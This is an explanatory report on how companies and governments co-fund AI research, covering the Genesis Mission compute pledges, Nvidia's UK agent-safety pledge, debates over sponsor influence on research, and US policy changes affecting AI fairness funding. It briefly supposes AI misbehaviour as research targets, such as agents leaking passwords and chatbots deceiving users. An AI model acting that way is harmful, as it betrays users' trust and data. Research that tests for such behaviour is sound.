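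The Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It then set up the Genesis Mission Consortium on 9 February 2026. *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the consortium as a single point of access to members and their resources. The consortium introduces possible partners, publicises calls for proposals, arranges agreements and tracks results.

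#### Who runs it and what members give

TechWerx, a partnership intermediary, administers the consortium for the department. RTI International, a research institute in North Carolina, manages TechWerx under an agreement with the department. Consortium members collaborate through four working groups, which cover AI model development and validation, data and standards, high-performance computing, and robotics.

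According to RTI International, the groups will work together "under future project agreements", so joining the consortium is only a first step. The later agreements will presumably determine who may use a company's credits, who owns the results and what happens if the company stops supplying credits.

By July 2026 the consortium had 63 members: all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. Their commitments came to more than $800 million and included computing, model access, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. The department did not say how much was cash or announce a minimum contribution. As with the NIST consortium, organizations can call themselves members whether their contribution is large or nominal.

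IBM offered up to $50 million in access to quantum computers over five years, according to GovCon Wire, a news site for government contractors. The department also chose IBM to lead one of its projects, so the company is both a donor and a recipient.

#### The $2.4 billion of October 2026

On 8 October the White House announced a much larger set of promises, totaling $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits from 11 companies. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported the total and the three largest amounts. A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026), added the figures for Anthropic and Google.

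| Company | Commitment | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 42% |
| AMD | $500 million | 21% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | $150 million | 6% |
| Google | $150 million | 6% |
| Six other companies together | $400 million | 17% |

Nvidia and AMD, which both design AI chips, account for more than three-fifths of the total. Chip companies have an unusually good reason to encourage new uses of computing, because they can sell chips to whichever laboratory or cloud company supports those uses.

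It is unclear whether the $2.4 billion includes the $800 million from July. If it does, the October promises added about $1.6 billion; if not, the two together exceed $3.2 billion. Federal agencies have committed about $5 billion, so the leverage ratio is about 0.5 to 0.65, based on the companies' own valuation of their contributions. Reports of the announcement do not give the period that the credits cover. If it is five years, as with IBM's offer, $2.4 billion would be $480 million a year.

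The announcement also came when cloud companies could not meet demand and were charging high prices. 凤凰网 noted that nobody had explained how the companies would reserve the promised capacity for scientists. In a shortage like this, credits cost the donor a lot of money, as in the last row of the worked example. An agency should want a guaranteed number of hours by a fixed date, since a balance in dollars is of little use to a team that cannot get a machine.

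As a precaution against dependence on a single supplier, the Department of Energy promised in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* that products made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that they should not be tied to one company's type of chip. If the department enforces this, a laboratory could move a model from Nvidia's machines to AMD's when its credits expire, though the move would still require extra programming and testing.

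#### How much goes to validation or safety

Neither the White House nor the department has published a figure for model validation or safety, and the share is probably small. RTI International listed fields where the consortium hopes for breakthroughs, including manufacturing, biotechnology, materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. The list did not include the study of AI systems' own risks.

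The working group on model development and validation comes closest. Validation in science usually means checking a model's predictions against reality. If a model predicts that a new alloy would suit a reactor, researchers would make a sample and measure whether it withstands heat as well as predicted. They would also want to know how far to trust the model on alloys unlike any in its training data.

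Some of this work overlaps with safety research. Methods for detecting when a model's inputs differ from its training data would be useful in self-driving cars as well as in research on alloys. But even if a scientific model passes every such test, the results don't show whether a chatbot deceives its users or a lender's software treats applicants fairly.

Even a small share of these sums would matter. One percent of $2.4 billion is $24 million, more than the $20 million NSF planned to spend on its entire Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, though the $24 million would come as computing time and software instead of cash.

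The mission's grants have a similar emphasis on science. The Department of Energy's $293 million call for proposals required large teams to have a private partner. Wilkinson reported that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits among the first 278 awards. Twelve second-phase and six first-phase projects followed in October, and the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297.

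The department chose the Genesis Mission projects from more than 5,000 proposals, the largest response in its history, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). It accepted fewer than 6 percent. Researchers evidently want to do this work, and the rejected proposals would be a good place to find teams that lack only computing.

### Nvidia's pledge to British safety research

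On 14 October 2026, six days after the Genesis announcement, Nvidia made a smaller pledge with a much clearer connection to safety. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised computing worth $250 million, or $50 million a year for five years, for research in the United Kingdom on the safety and security of AI agents. The company said in a press release quoted in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) that the computing would come through its British cloud partners.

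Even at a steep discount, this is a lot of computing for the field. One year of it is nominally worth about £37 million, more than the Alignment Project, including its cloud credits. Nvidia promised four times as much to the Genesis Mission but set none of it aside for safety.

Research on agents can use computing on this scale. To test whether an agent will leak a password, a team may need to run it through thousands of simulated working days, each with hundreds of steps, and repeat the runs after changing a safeguard. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) listed tests of agents and work to reduce their risks among the intended uses. Researchers will also study the security of open models and defences against real attacks, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

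#### Who will receive the computing

Most of it is for the wider research community, as Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reported from Nvidia's statement. Three institutions will receive part of the rest:

- The British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by the University of Oxford, develops ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and work alongside people.
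- The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI systems and ways to make AI easier to build and use.
- Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics.

Only Imperial's description is mainly about safety. BOLD and SOFAIR could certainly do safety research with the computing, which Nvidia has said is for that purpose. But a laboratory that invents a new kind of model will want to train it, and most of the same training runs could serve either safety research or model development, so someone will have to decide which runs qualify as safety research.

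Neither Nvidia nor the British government appears to have said who will distribute the computing. When Nvidia announced the pledge, it did not explain how it would divide the computing among the laboratories, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). Imperial gave Carrillo no details of the projects or departments that would benefit. UK AISI would be an obvious choice to distribute the larger part, since it has already sorted through more than 800 applications for the Alignment Project, but nobody has announced a role for it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, welcomed the pledge as a donation and did not mention any accompanying public money.

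By the definitions used for American programmes, the pledge is a private gift until a public body joins in. It would become co-funding if, for example, a British research council paid the salaries of the people who use the machines. Somebody will need to pay them, because the pledge covers only computing. If an agent safety researcher uses $100,000 of computing a year, which is a guess, $50 million would supply 500 researchers for a year.

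#### What the pledge may cost Nvidia

EconoTimes noted that the names of the cloud partners and the terms of their arrangements were also unsettled. The terms will determine how much the pledge costs Nvidia. It could buy hours from the partners at market price, which would cost it close to the full amount. It could instead give the partners discounted chips in return for free hours, which would cost it less because it makes a profit on every chip. Either way, Nvidia would recover some of the value if the partners bought more of its chips to meet the demand.

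Nvidia also announced plans to invest in five British start-ups. These investments are separate from the $250 million and have little to do with AI safety. Riverlane, for example, corrects errors in quantum computers, and Prima Mente builds biological models for research on brain diseases.

Because Nvidia fixed its pledge in dollars, the amount of research the pledge supports will depend on prices that Nvidia influences. At $2.50 an hour, $50 million buys 20 million GPU hours. If the hourly price of the same chip halved by the fifth year, the same $50 million would buy 40 million. It would buy far fewer if the partners supplied only the newest and most expensive machines at list price.

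## Whether sponsors shape the research they pay for

Amazon sells face recognition software and Nvidia sells the chips that run AI agents, and both companies have offered money or computing for research that could expose faults in such products. Research is independent of its sponsor to the extent that the sponsor cannot change what researchers study, how they study it or what they report. A sponsor may be able to influence these decisions at five stages: the choice of topic, the selection of projects, access to data and models, publication, and renewal of the funding.

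### What agency-only selection protects

| Stage | What a sponsor could do | Effect of agency-only selection |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Help to write a call that leaves out awkward subjects | None, because the partners agree the topic before anyone applies |
| Selection | Favour friendly researchers or block critics | Prevents both, but critics may still decide not to apply |
| Access to data and models | Supply only some of the data, or only for study designs it likes | None |
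| Publication | Delay a paper or ask for a softer conclusion | None without a separate rule on publishing |
| Renewal | End the programme, or offer further money only to researchers it likes | None beyond the programme's own competitions |

NSF and Amazon limited what their fairness programme could fund before anyone applied. In the 2019 call, NSF expected each lead researcher to have expertise in computer science and required every project to include some innovation in computing. A sociologist who wanted to argue that police should not use face recognition at all would have needed a computer scientist to lead the project and a new computing method or tool to qualify. The partners also expected the research to lead people to accept AI systems more widely, which is good for Amazon's sales. NSF's computing directorate might well have written the same call by itself, so we can't tell from the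 wording which partner wanted what.

The rule on selection also had a gap, because NSF could choose only from the proposals it received. Nicholas Weber, who studies research funding at the University of Washington, described the problem in *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, Government Technology's reprint of a 2019 Seattle Times article. Some researchers refuse company money to avoid a conflict of interest, so they would have to pass up the federal programme best suited to their work. The people most inclined to criticise Amazon were probably the most likely not to apply.

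Amazon could offer the winners software and computing, but they did not have to use either. That freedom was enough for a project that relied on public records, like the one on foster care. It would not have helped a team that needed Amazon's internal data, which the company could decline to share. NSF protected publication by requiring researchers to publish their results promptly, but another agency could choose winners on its own without adding that requirement.

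The call also pointed applicants to the Amazon Research Awards, the company's own grant programme. Weber called this "completely bizarre and novel". NSF's spokesman, Robert Margetta, replied that the agency tries to tell researchers about every source of funding it can. But a researcher whose three-year grant is running out may look to those awards for further funding, and NSF does not select the winners.

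### The case against company money

The critics' argument has three premises:

1. Companies have a stake in what researchers find out about their products.
2. Company funding shifts the questions researchers ask or the conclusions they reach.
3. Rules about who selects the projects do not prevent this.

If all three are true, a partnership spends public money on skewed research and lends it the agency's good name.

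Shortly before the Amazon programme began, Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto and Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested Amazon's face recognition product, Rekognition. They found that it identified the gender of women and darker-skinned people less accurately than IBM's and Microsoft's products did. Amazon disputed their methods and said they had not tested the latest version of Rekognition. When the programme began, Amazon vice president Prem Natarajan wrote that fair systems were critical to keeping customers' trust. Amazon therefore has a good reason to want to find bias in its products, but less reason to want outsiders to publish what they find.

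Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, made the argument in *Nature* in May 2019, while researchers were preparing proposals for Amazon's programme. He accepted that companies should contribute to the future of AI but wrote that they "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research", according to *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which he helped to direct. His complaint concerns the choice of topic, which NSF's selection rule does not cover. Benkler wanted governments to fund independent research and to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers through protected databases. He also wanted strict limits on industry's role in policy panels, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019).

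Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, built their case on a comparison with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies promised to cooperate with health researchers and set up a body to fund them. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. Company lawyers often decided what to fund, and they turned down proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive. The companies could then tell juries how many universities they supported.

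Abdalla and Abdalla saw a similar pattern after 2016, when technology companies lost public trust and began to pay for research on ethics. Their examples included Amazon's programme with NSF, and they cited Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI as evidence that such bodies serve their corporate members. They did not accuse the companies of a deliberate plan. Lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, but no comparable collection existed for technology companies. They argued that researchers who need a company's money will drift towards questions the company likes, whatever anyone intends.

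They also conceded that the comparison is imperfect, since most people think technology, unlike cigarettes, has done more good than harm. Another difference is that the tobacco companies controlled their own fund, whereas Amazon had to accept NSF's choices.

*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that companies influence research through more than grants. Recent advances in AI, in this account, came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few companies, so academics who want to study modern AI depend on those companies even if a federal agency pays their salaries. Meredith Whittaker compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped what American universities studied and punished dissenters. If she is right, a rule about who reads grant proposals addresses only a small part of the problem, and refusing Amazon's $10 million would not have made the field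 independent.

### How NSF and others replied

In a written response to Benkler sent to AIwire, NSF pointed to the programme's rules on selection and open results, and added that partnerships help research reach the market faster. The rules are a reasonable answer on selection and publication. They don't address Benkler's point about who frames the research, and faster commercial use partly benefits the sponsor.

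The fullest defence came from *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, published by the think tank Brookings. None of the grant holders Brookings contacted had concerns about the selection process. That is mildly reassuring, but grant winners seldom complain about how they were selected, and researchers who had refused to apply would have been more informative. Brookings disclosed that both NSF and Amazon donate to it.

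Its account of the projects is better evidence. One team was testing whether members of the public could audit AI systems together. Volunteers might install a browser extension that records how an online service treats them, and the pooled records could reveal discrimination that no single user would notice. This method could embarrass any large online company, including Amazon. This project and the Buffalo team's paper against a risk-scoring tool in child welfare suggest that the programme did not avoid research critical of AI. However, neither team set out to test an Amazon product.

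Brookings also argued that companies might give more attention to research they had helped to fund. As an example of what a company's attention can achieve, it cited a fairness measure that Sandra Wachter of Oxford University and her colleagues had championed. Amazon built the measure into one of its cloud services, which made it much easier for other developers to use.

Weber proposed a simpler approach, telling VentureBeat, "Just give money to the National Science Foundation." Open Philanthropy later did roughly this for NSF's safety programme. A gift would remove the company's separate agreement with each winner and much of its contact with them. But the donor could still discuss the topic with NSF beforehand and decide afterwards whether to give again.

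### Evidence from medicine

The second premise is empirical, and medicine has the best data on it. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review that Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Two assessors screened the papers and extracted the data, and the team pooled the results where the papers had measured the same thing.

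| Outcome in industry-sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| The findings on harms favoured the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| The study had a low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

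A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies reached favourable conclusions, 67 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The interval for the four papers on harms is too wide to support much of a conclusion, running from a large reduction to nearly a tripling.

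The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. The reviewers found no difference on the other standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups. A referee who examined only the quality of the methods would therefore have missed whatever made the sponsored studies' results more favourable.

When it announced the review, the University of Sydney (2017) listed several ways a sponsor could influence a study, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company might test its drug against too low a dose of a rival's, which would make its own drug look better even if everyone involved were properly blinded.

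Some of the difference in results could also have an innocent explanation. Companies fund large trials of drugs that have done well in early tests, so their trials ought to succeed more often than average. This explains the fourth row less well, because a drug's effectiveness is not a reason to write a conclusion that the results do not support. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that industry sponsorship does introduce a bias.

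It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI. The companies in the review ran the studies themselves or paid for all or part of them, whereas NSF chose the projects that Amazon supported. Medical trials also tend to test whether one product works, while much of the research on fairness concerns methods that no company owns. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that pays a laboratory to evaluate the developer's own model.

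### Company ties in AI and social media research

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for financial ties between 14 technology companies and computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They concentrated on professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, and could establish the funding of 33. Of these, 19 (58 percent) had received grants or awards from the companies. With graduate fellowships and past jobs included, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie.

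The funding of another 16 professors who wrote about ethics was unknown, so the share with direct company funding could be from 39 to 71 percent. Of the 83 professors working on AI in general whose funding was known, 48 had received company money, also 58 percent. The companies were evidently no more likely to fund professors who wrote about ethics than professors who built AI systems. The figures show how few AI professors at these universities have avoided company money altogether, but they don't cover what the professors concluded.

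More recent work on social media comes closer to testing the premise. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for authors whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had recently employed or funded, or who had worked with the companies' staff. "Recently" meant within three to five years, depending on each journal's disclosure rules.

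Company ties appeared in 49 percent of the articles, but a reader could have learned of a tie from only 20 percent. Even among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie. Only about a fifth of the 1,210 authors had any tie, and the top tenth had 79 percent of all the years of company support.

Journals rely on editors and reviewers to catch biased work, but many of them also had company ties, including about a third of the 80 academic editors and 30 percent of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published. From this, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that only one article in five had no company ties among its authors, editors or reviewers. That estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named.

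The study defined a tie broadly. A single tied author among ten was enough, and a Google grant counted even if the article was about Facebook. But the public records were very incomplete. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, only 14 percent of the years of company funding listed there appeared in the public data. The researchers also disclosed their own ties, including money and cloud credits from Microsoft to a university centre where two of them work.

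The study's most relevant result is that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. A platform can add a warning label if careless users spread false news, but it may have to change the product that earns its money if its ranking system spreads it. This pattern fits the second premise. However, the study did not compare the findings of tied and independent researchers on the same question, and it could not establish what caused the pattern.

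#### Selection without corruption

That pattern could arise because company money changes researchers' interests, or because companies seek out researchers whose interests already suit them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the second process, which philosophers of science call industrial selection.

In one example, several groups of scientists were studying drugs for irregular heartbeats, using different methods. The manufacturers funded those whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective. With more money, these scientists published more and gained influence over the field. None of them had to falsify anything or even change their minds.

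Industrial selection works only if the company can choose whom to support, and NSF's rule leaves that choice to the agency alone. This is a stronger defence of the rule than NSF offered. The rule does not stop researchers from adjusting their plans to please a sponsor, but it prevents industrial selection, which is the hardest mechanism to detect because it does not require anyone to behave badly.

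#### Control through data

Selection rules are much less useful when the company owns the evidence. Before the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on experiments about Facebook's and Instagram's effects on voters. The two academic leaders, who already had ties to Meta, picked their colleagues from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project. Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission".

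During the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which means the results may not reflect normal conditions. The academics did not mention these measures in their published paper, so its reviewers could not take them into account.

Statistical choices can also matter, because a company can hold evidence of harm to a stricter standard than evidence of benefit without breaking any rule. In one of the experiments, people who stopped using the platform became 2.6 percent less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The result had a p-value of 0.015, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.5 percent of the time if leaving the platform had no effect. After correction for the many outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. An earlier study by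 Meta staff on the benefits of Facebook for well-being had used a limit of 0.1, under which the corrected election result would have counted as significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and the two studies had different teams, so the difference in standards may be ordinary variation.

When a safety researcher tests an unreleased model, the developer decides which version to provide, for how long and with what safeguards. Even if an agency chose the project, it has no say in these decisions unless the partners agreed on access beforehand.

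#### What would settle the matter

A correlation between company money and findings that suit the company can be a reason for readers to be careful, but it does not by itself show that the money caused the findings. Scientists may attract company support because they are already famous, and the most famous ones also publish in the best-known journals.

None of these studies measured programmes in which an agency chose the projects and a company paid part of the cost. Nobody appears to have compared papers from the 34 joint NSF-Amazon awards with papers from fairness grants that NSF funded alone. Such a comparison would show how often the research in each group tested commercial products and how often it found fault with them. It would need to allow for differences in topic, and 34 awards is a small number, but NSF's public records would provide most of the data.

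### The Health Effects Institute

The United States has a much longer record of joint funding in research on air pollution. In the late 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was setting limits on car exhaust, and stricter limits cost vehicle makers money. Each side had reason to distrust any study the other paid for. In 1980 the EPA and the vehicle makers founded the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit research body in Boston, and agreed to share its core costs roughly equally.

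The institute's structure keeps both sponsors away from the science. In a presentation on its history, the Health Effects Institute described most of the steps:

1. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on who sits on the board.
2. The board appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors to approve them.
3. The Research Committee selects studies through open competition.
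4. The Review Committee examines all the finished work. It has no role in choosing or overseeing studies, according to MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*, so its members have no reason to defend a project they once picked.
5. The institute publishes every result, whether positive or negative, with the Review Committee's commentary.

These rules protect selection and publication well. The sponsors still have some influence over topics because they comment on the institute's five-year plans. But a regulator and the companies it regulates want different things, so neither can easily steer a plan without the other objecting. NSF, by contrast, does not regulate Amazon, and in their joint call both partners hoped that people would accept AI more readily. The nearest equivalent to the institute in AI would be a fund paid for jointly by developers and an agency able to restrict their products. The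 AI Safety Fund moved away from that model in 2025, when the donor companies' own association took over from an independent manager.

#### The reanalysis of two disputed studies

The institute's hardest test began in 1997, when the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, specks of soot and other matter small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The agency relied heavily on two studies. In one, Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults in six cities and found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest. The other used American Cancer Society data on more than 500,000 people and found that the death rate was 17 percent higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted.

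Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers had promised participants confidentiality and did not want to give their records to opponents of the limits. Both sides could accept the Health Effects Institute, which chose an outside team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it access to the records.

Krewski's team first checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates. It then repeated the original calculations and got 28 and 18 percent, almost the same as before. It also tried other statistical models and added factors that the first researchers had left out. The link between particles and deaths remained, although it was stronger among people with less education, and sulphur dioxide also appeared to contribute.

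A weaker result would have suited the vehicle makers, who were paying about half of the institute's core budget, but the institute published the findings in 2000. The separation of sponsors from scientists held even though a great deal of money depended on the answer. This separation also let a body that both sides trusted examine private data without making them public.

The arrangement has lasted. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) reports a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, and HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards, lists another towards the plan for 2025 to 2030. The institute published 17 major reports in 2025. Either sponsor could still stop paying, and the EPA's share is exposed to political as well as commercial changes.

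### The alcohol trial that NIH stopped

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) alone selected a large trial of moderate drinking for funding, but the trial still failed. Researchers planned to assign about 7,800 people aged 50 or over to have either one alcoholic drink a day or none, follow them for around six years, and compare their rates of heart disease and diabetes. Five large drinks companies agreed to pay roughly two-thirds of the trial's cost of about $100 million through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that Congress created to accept private donations for the agency's work.

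The foundation was formally the intermediary between the companies and the research. But in March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that officials at NIH's alcohol institute and the scientist who later led the trial had met directly with industry representatives in 2013 and 2014 to ask for support, and had suggested that the trial could show that moderate drinking was good for the heart. NIH bars its employees from soliciting donations.

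In a report that June, advisers to the NIH director found that officials had kept these contacts from colleagues and had given the eventual winner an advantage in what should have been an open competition. They also criticised the design of the trial, which was large and long enough to detect a benefit to the heart but probably not an increase in cancer. Even honest data could therefore have made alcohol look safer than it is. NIH ended the trial, which had enrolled 105 people.

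The ban on soliciting failed before formal selection began. By the time reviewers saw a proposal, the officials, the lead scientist and the donors had discussed the question and the likely answer. An independent review panel can judge whether a design will answer its question, but it may not notice that someone has chosen a question with a convenient answer.

An agency has to talk to its partner before a joint programme begins, as NSF did with Amazon. The danger in the alcohol trial came from including a future applicant in such talks and from discussing what the research would find. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing a record of its meetings with the sponsor and barring anyone who took part in them from applying.

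### The National Football League's gift

In 2012 the National Football League promised $30 million to the Foundation for the NIH for research on brain injuries and other topics in sports medicine. The league called the gift unrestricted. At the time, thousands of former players were suing the league over the effects of repeated blows to the head.

NIH later held a competition for a study of chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in many former players. Doctors can diagnose it with certainty only after death, so the study would look for ways to detect it in living people. NIH's reviewers chose a team led by Robert Stern of Boston University, who had publicly criticised the league. The study would cost about $16 million over seven years.

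ESPN reported in December 2015 that the National Football League (NFL) had refused to pay for a study led by Robert Stern. Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee investigated and concluded in May 2016 that the NFL had improperly tried to influence the choice of researchers. League representatives had questioned Stern's objectivity and the quality of the grant review. One of the league's own medical advisers had been part of a competing application. The NFL denied any impropriety and said it had raised legitimate concerns about a conflict of interest.

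NIH kept its decision and paid the full $16 million itself, so the selection rule held. But the league's gift was not unrestricted as promised, because the league had not yet handed over the money and could still decide, project by project, whether to pay. Protecting Stern's study left NIH with $16 million less to spend elsewhere. The partnership ended in 2017 with more than half of the $30 million unspent.

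If an agency collects the whole gift before it opens the competition, the sponsor can't later refuse to fund a project the agency has chosen. Split funding leaves room for that refusal. In the fairness programme, VentureBeat noted, Amazon could review the budget and negotiate terms before signing its agreement with each winner. There is no sign that Amazon ever turned down a project NSF had chosen, but it could have, as the NFL could, and NSF would then have had to find the missing money or shrink the project.

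## How changes in federal policy alter what is funded

NIH could still fund Robert Stern's study after the National Football League refused to pay for it. Since January 2025, however, the federal government has been the partner backing out of research on fairness in AI. Agencies have mostly stopped naming fairness as an aim and have removed the word "safety" from several titles, but they still ask for research on interpretability, security and testing.

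### The NIST consortium's new agreement

In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told agencies to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and NIST cited the order that week when it announced its consortium. President Trump rescinded the order on returning to office in January 2025. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, but by 19 February news outlets were reporting plans to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. NIST supports its consortium with staff instead of grants, so such cuts would directly reduce the government's contribution to the partnership.

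In early March 2025, NIST sent the members a revised cooperative research agreement. According to Biometric Update, NIST told the scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the president's directive against "ideological bias" in AI had reached government scientists and their outside partners.

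NIST's public invitations to join the consortium changed in the same way. The table compares the expertise NIST sought from members in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) with the list on its application page in October 2026.

| When NIST asked for it | Expertise |
|---|---|
| Both years | Data and its documentation; measurement; governance; system design; deployment; testing and evaluation; explainability and interpretability; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis |
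| 2023 only | Safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; fairness; red-teaming; human-AI teaming; methods that study technology and society together |
| 2026 only | Security vulnerabilities |

A list of expertise does not allocate money, and a member could still measure unequal error rates under "testing and evaluation". Some safety work has also continued without being called "safety". On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. One restarts the earlier consortium's work on chemical and biological security, and another is writing templates for documenting data sets and models, much as the Partnership on AI did with ABOUT ML. A third has "bias effects" in its title but covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It aims to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.

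The consortium had grown to more than 280 organisations by then. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. A charity that had joined to work on fairness could therefore either accept a programme that no longer mentioned fairness or leave. NIST now warns applicants that the consortium's activities may change with government priorities.

It is hard to tell how much the members' actual work changed. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so there is little to compare the new programme with.

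### NSF's priorities and the terminated grants

NSF went further by withdrawing money it had already awarded. In a statement of priorities published on 18 April 2025, NSF (2025) declared that its efforts to widen participation in science must be open to all Americans. Projects whose impact was limited to groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex no longer fitted its priorities. NSF then terminated grants on subjects including diversity, environmental justice and misinformation, and refused to consider appeals.

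The statement and the guidance published with it did not ban research on fairness in AI. Researchers could still study people by protected characteristics if three conditions held: the characteristic was intrinsic to the research question, the project was not about getting particular groups into science, and it filled an important gap in knowledge. NSF's example was technology for people with disabilities. A study of whether a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with women's voices than men's would seem to meet these conditions, as would much of the research NSF had funded with Amazon.

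Some work of this kind lost its funding. The first 380 or so terminated grants included one for a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. Others funded work to help people recognise deepfakes, which NSF might once have called transparency research. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes how GenderMag, a method for finding software features that serve women less well than men, lost two grants. This happened even though the method has an obvious commercial use, since software that works for more people can win more customers.

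#### How many concerned AI fairness

Nobody appears to have published a count of terminated projects in this area. NSF had ended more than 1,600 projects of all kinds by 8 July 2025, according to *Unraveling federal award terminations* (2026). Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software, later put the total at 1,752 grants worth about $1.4 billion. It dated the terminations to late 2025 and early 2026, but if the July count is right, most of them happened earlier.

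Searching the titles of terminated grants for "AI" and "bias" would not reliably identify those that funded work on AI fairness. Senator Ted Cruz's 2024 report listed 3,483 NSF grants that he considered ideological, and slightly more than half of the first grants terminated were on that list, according to Education Week (2025). ProPublica found that many grants in the report had nothing to do with diversity programmes. Research on plant biodiversity seemed to be included because of the word "diversity". A search for "bias" would similarly return statistical research on sampling errors.

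Some terminated projects that mention both AI and equity were about education. Judicial Watch, a conservative group that supports the cuts, singled out a $2.4 million Arizona State University project called Black Girls as Creators, which taught girls about AI but did not test AI systems for fairness. A reliable count of terminated fairness research would require reading the abstracts and classifying such projects by a published rule.

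The records are also incomplete. In May 2026, Grant Witness (2026), a volunteer project that tracks terminated grants, reported that NSF had not updated its public list of them since June 2025. Scott (2026) reports in *NSF grant data update* that, according to the project's data, NSF grants still terminated in June 2026 had $762 million in unspent funds. By then, NSF was terminating another round of grants.

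NSF also excused the researchers from filing final reports and the usual public summaries of their findings. The public may therefore have paid for two years of work on a project that stopped halfway and have no account of it.

### The arguments over fairness

NSF's stated reason was that taxpayers' money should go to research that fits the agency's mission and the administration's priorities. On misinformation, it argued that federal grants should not help anyone suppress lawful speech. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order barring agencies from buying AI models with what he called ideological agendas. He wanted the government to use only AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality" (Michigan Public, 2025). The order counted diversity, equity and inclusion among the ideologies that threatened reliable AI.

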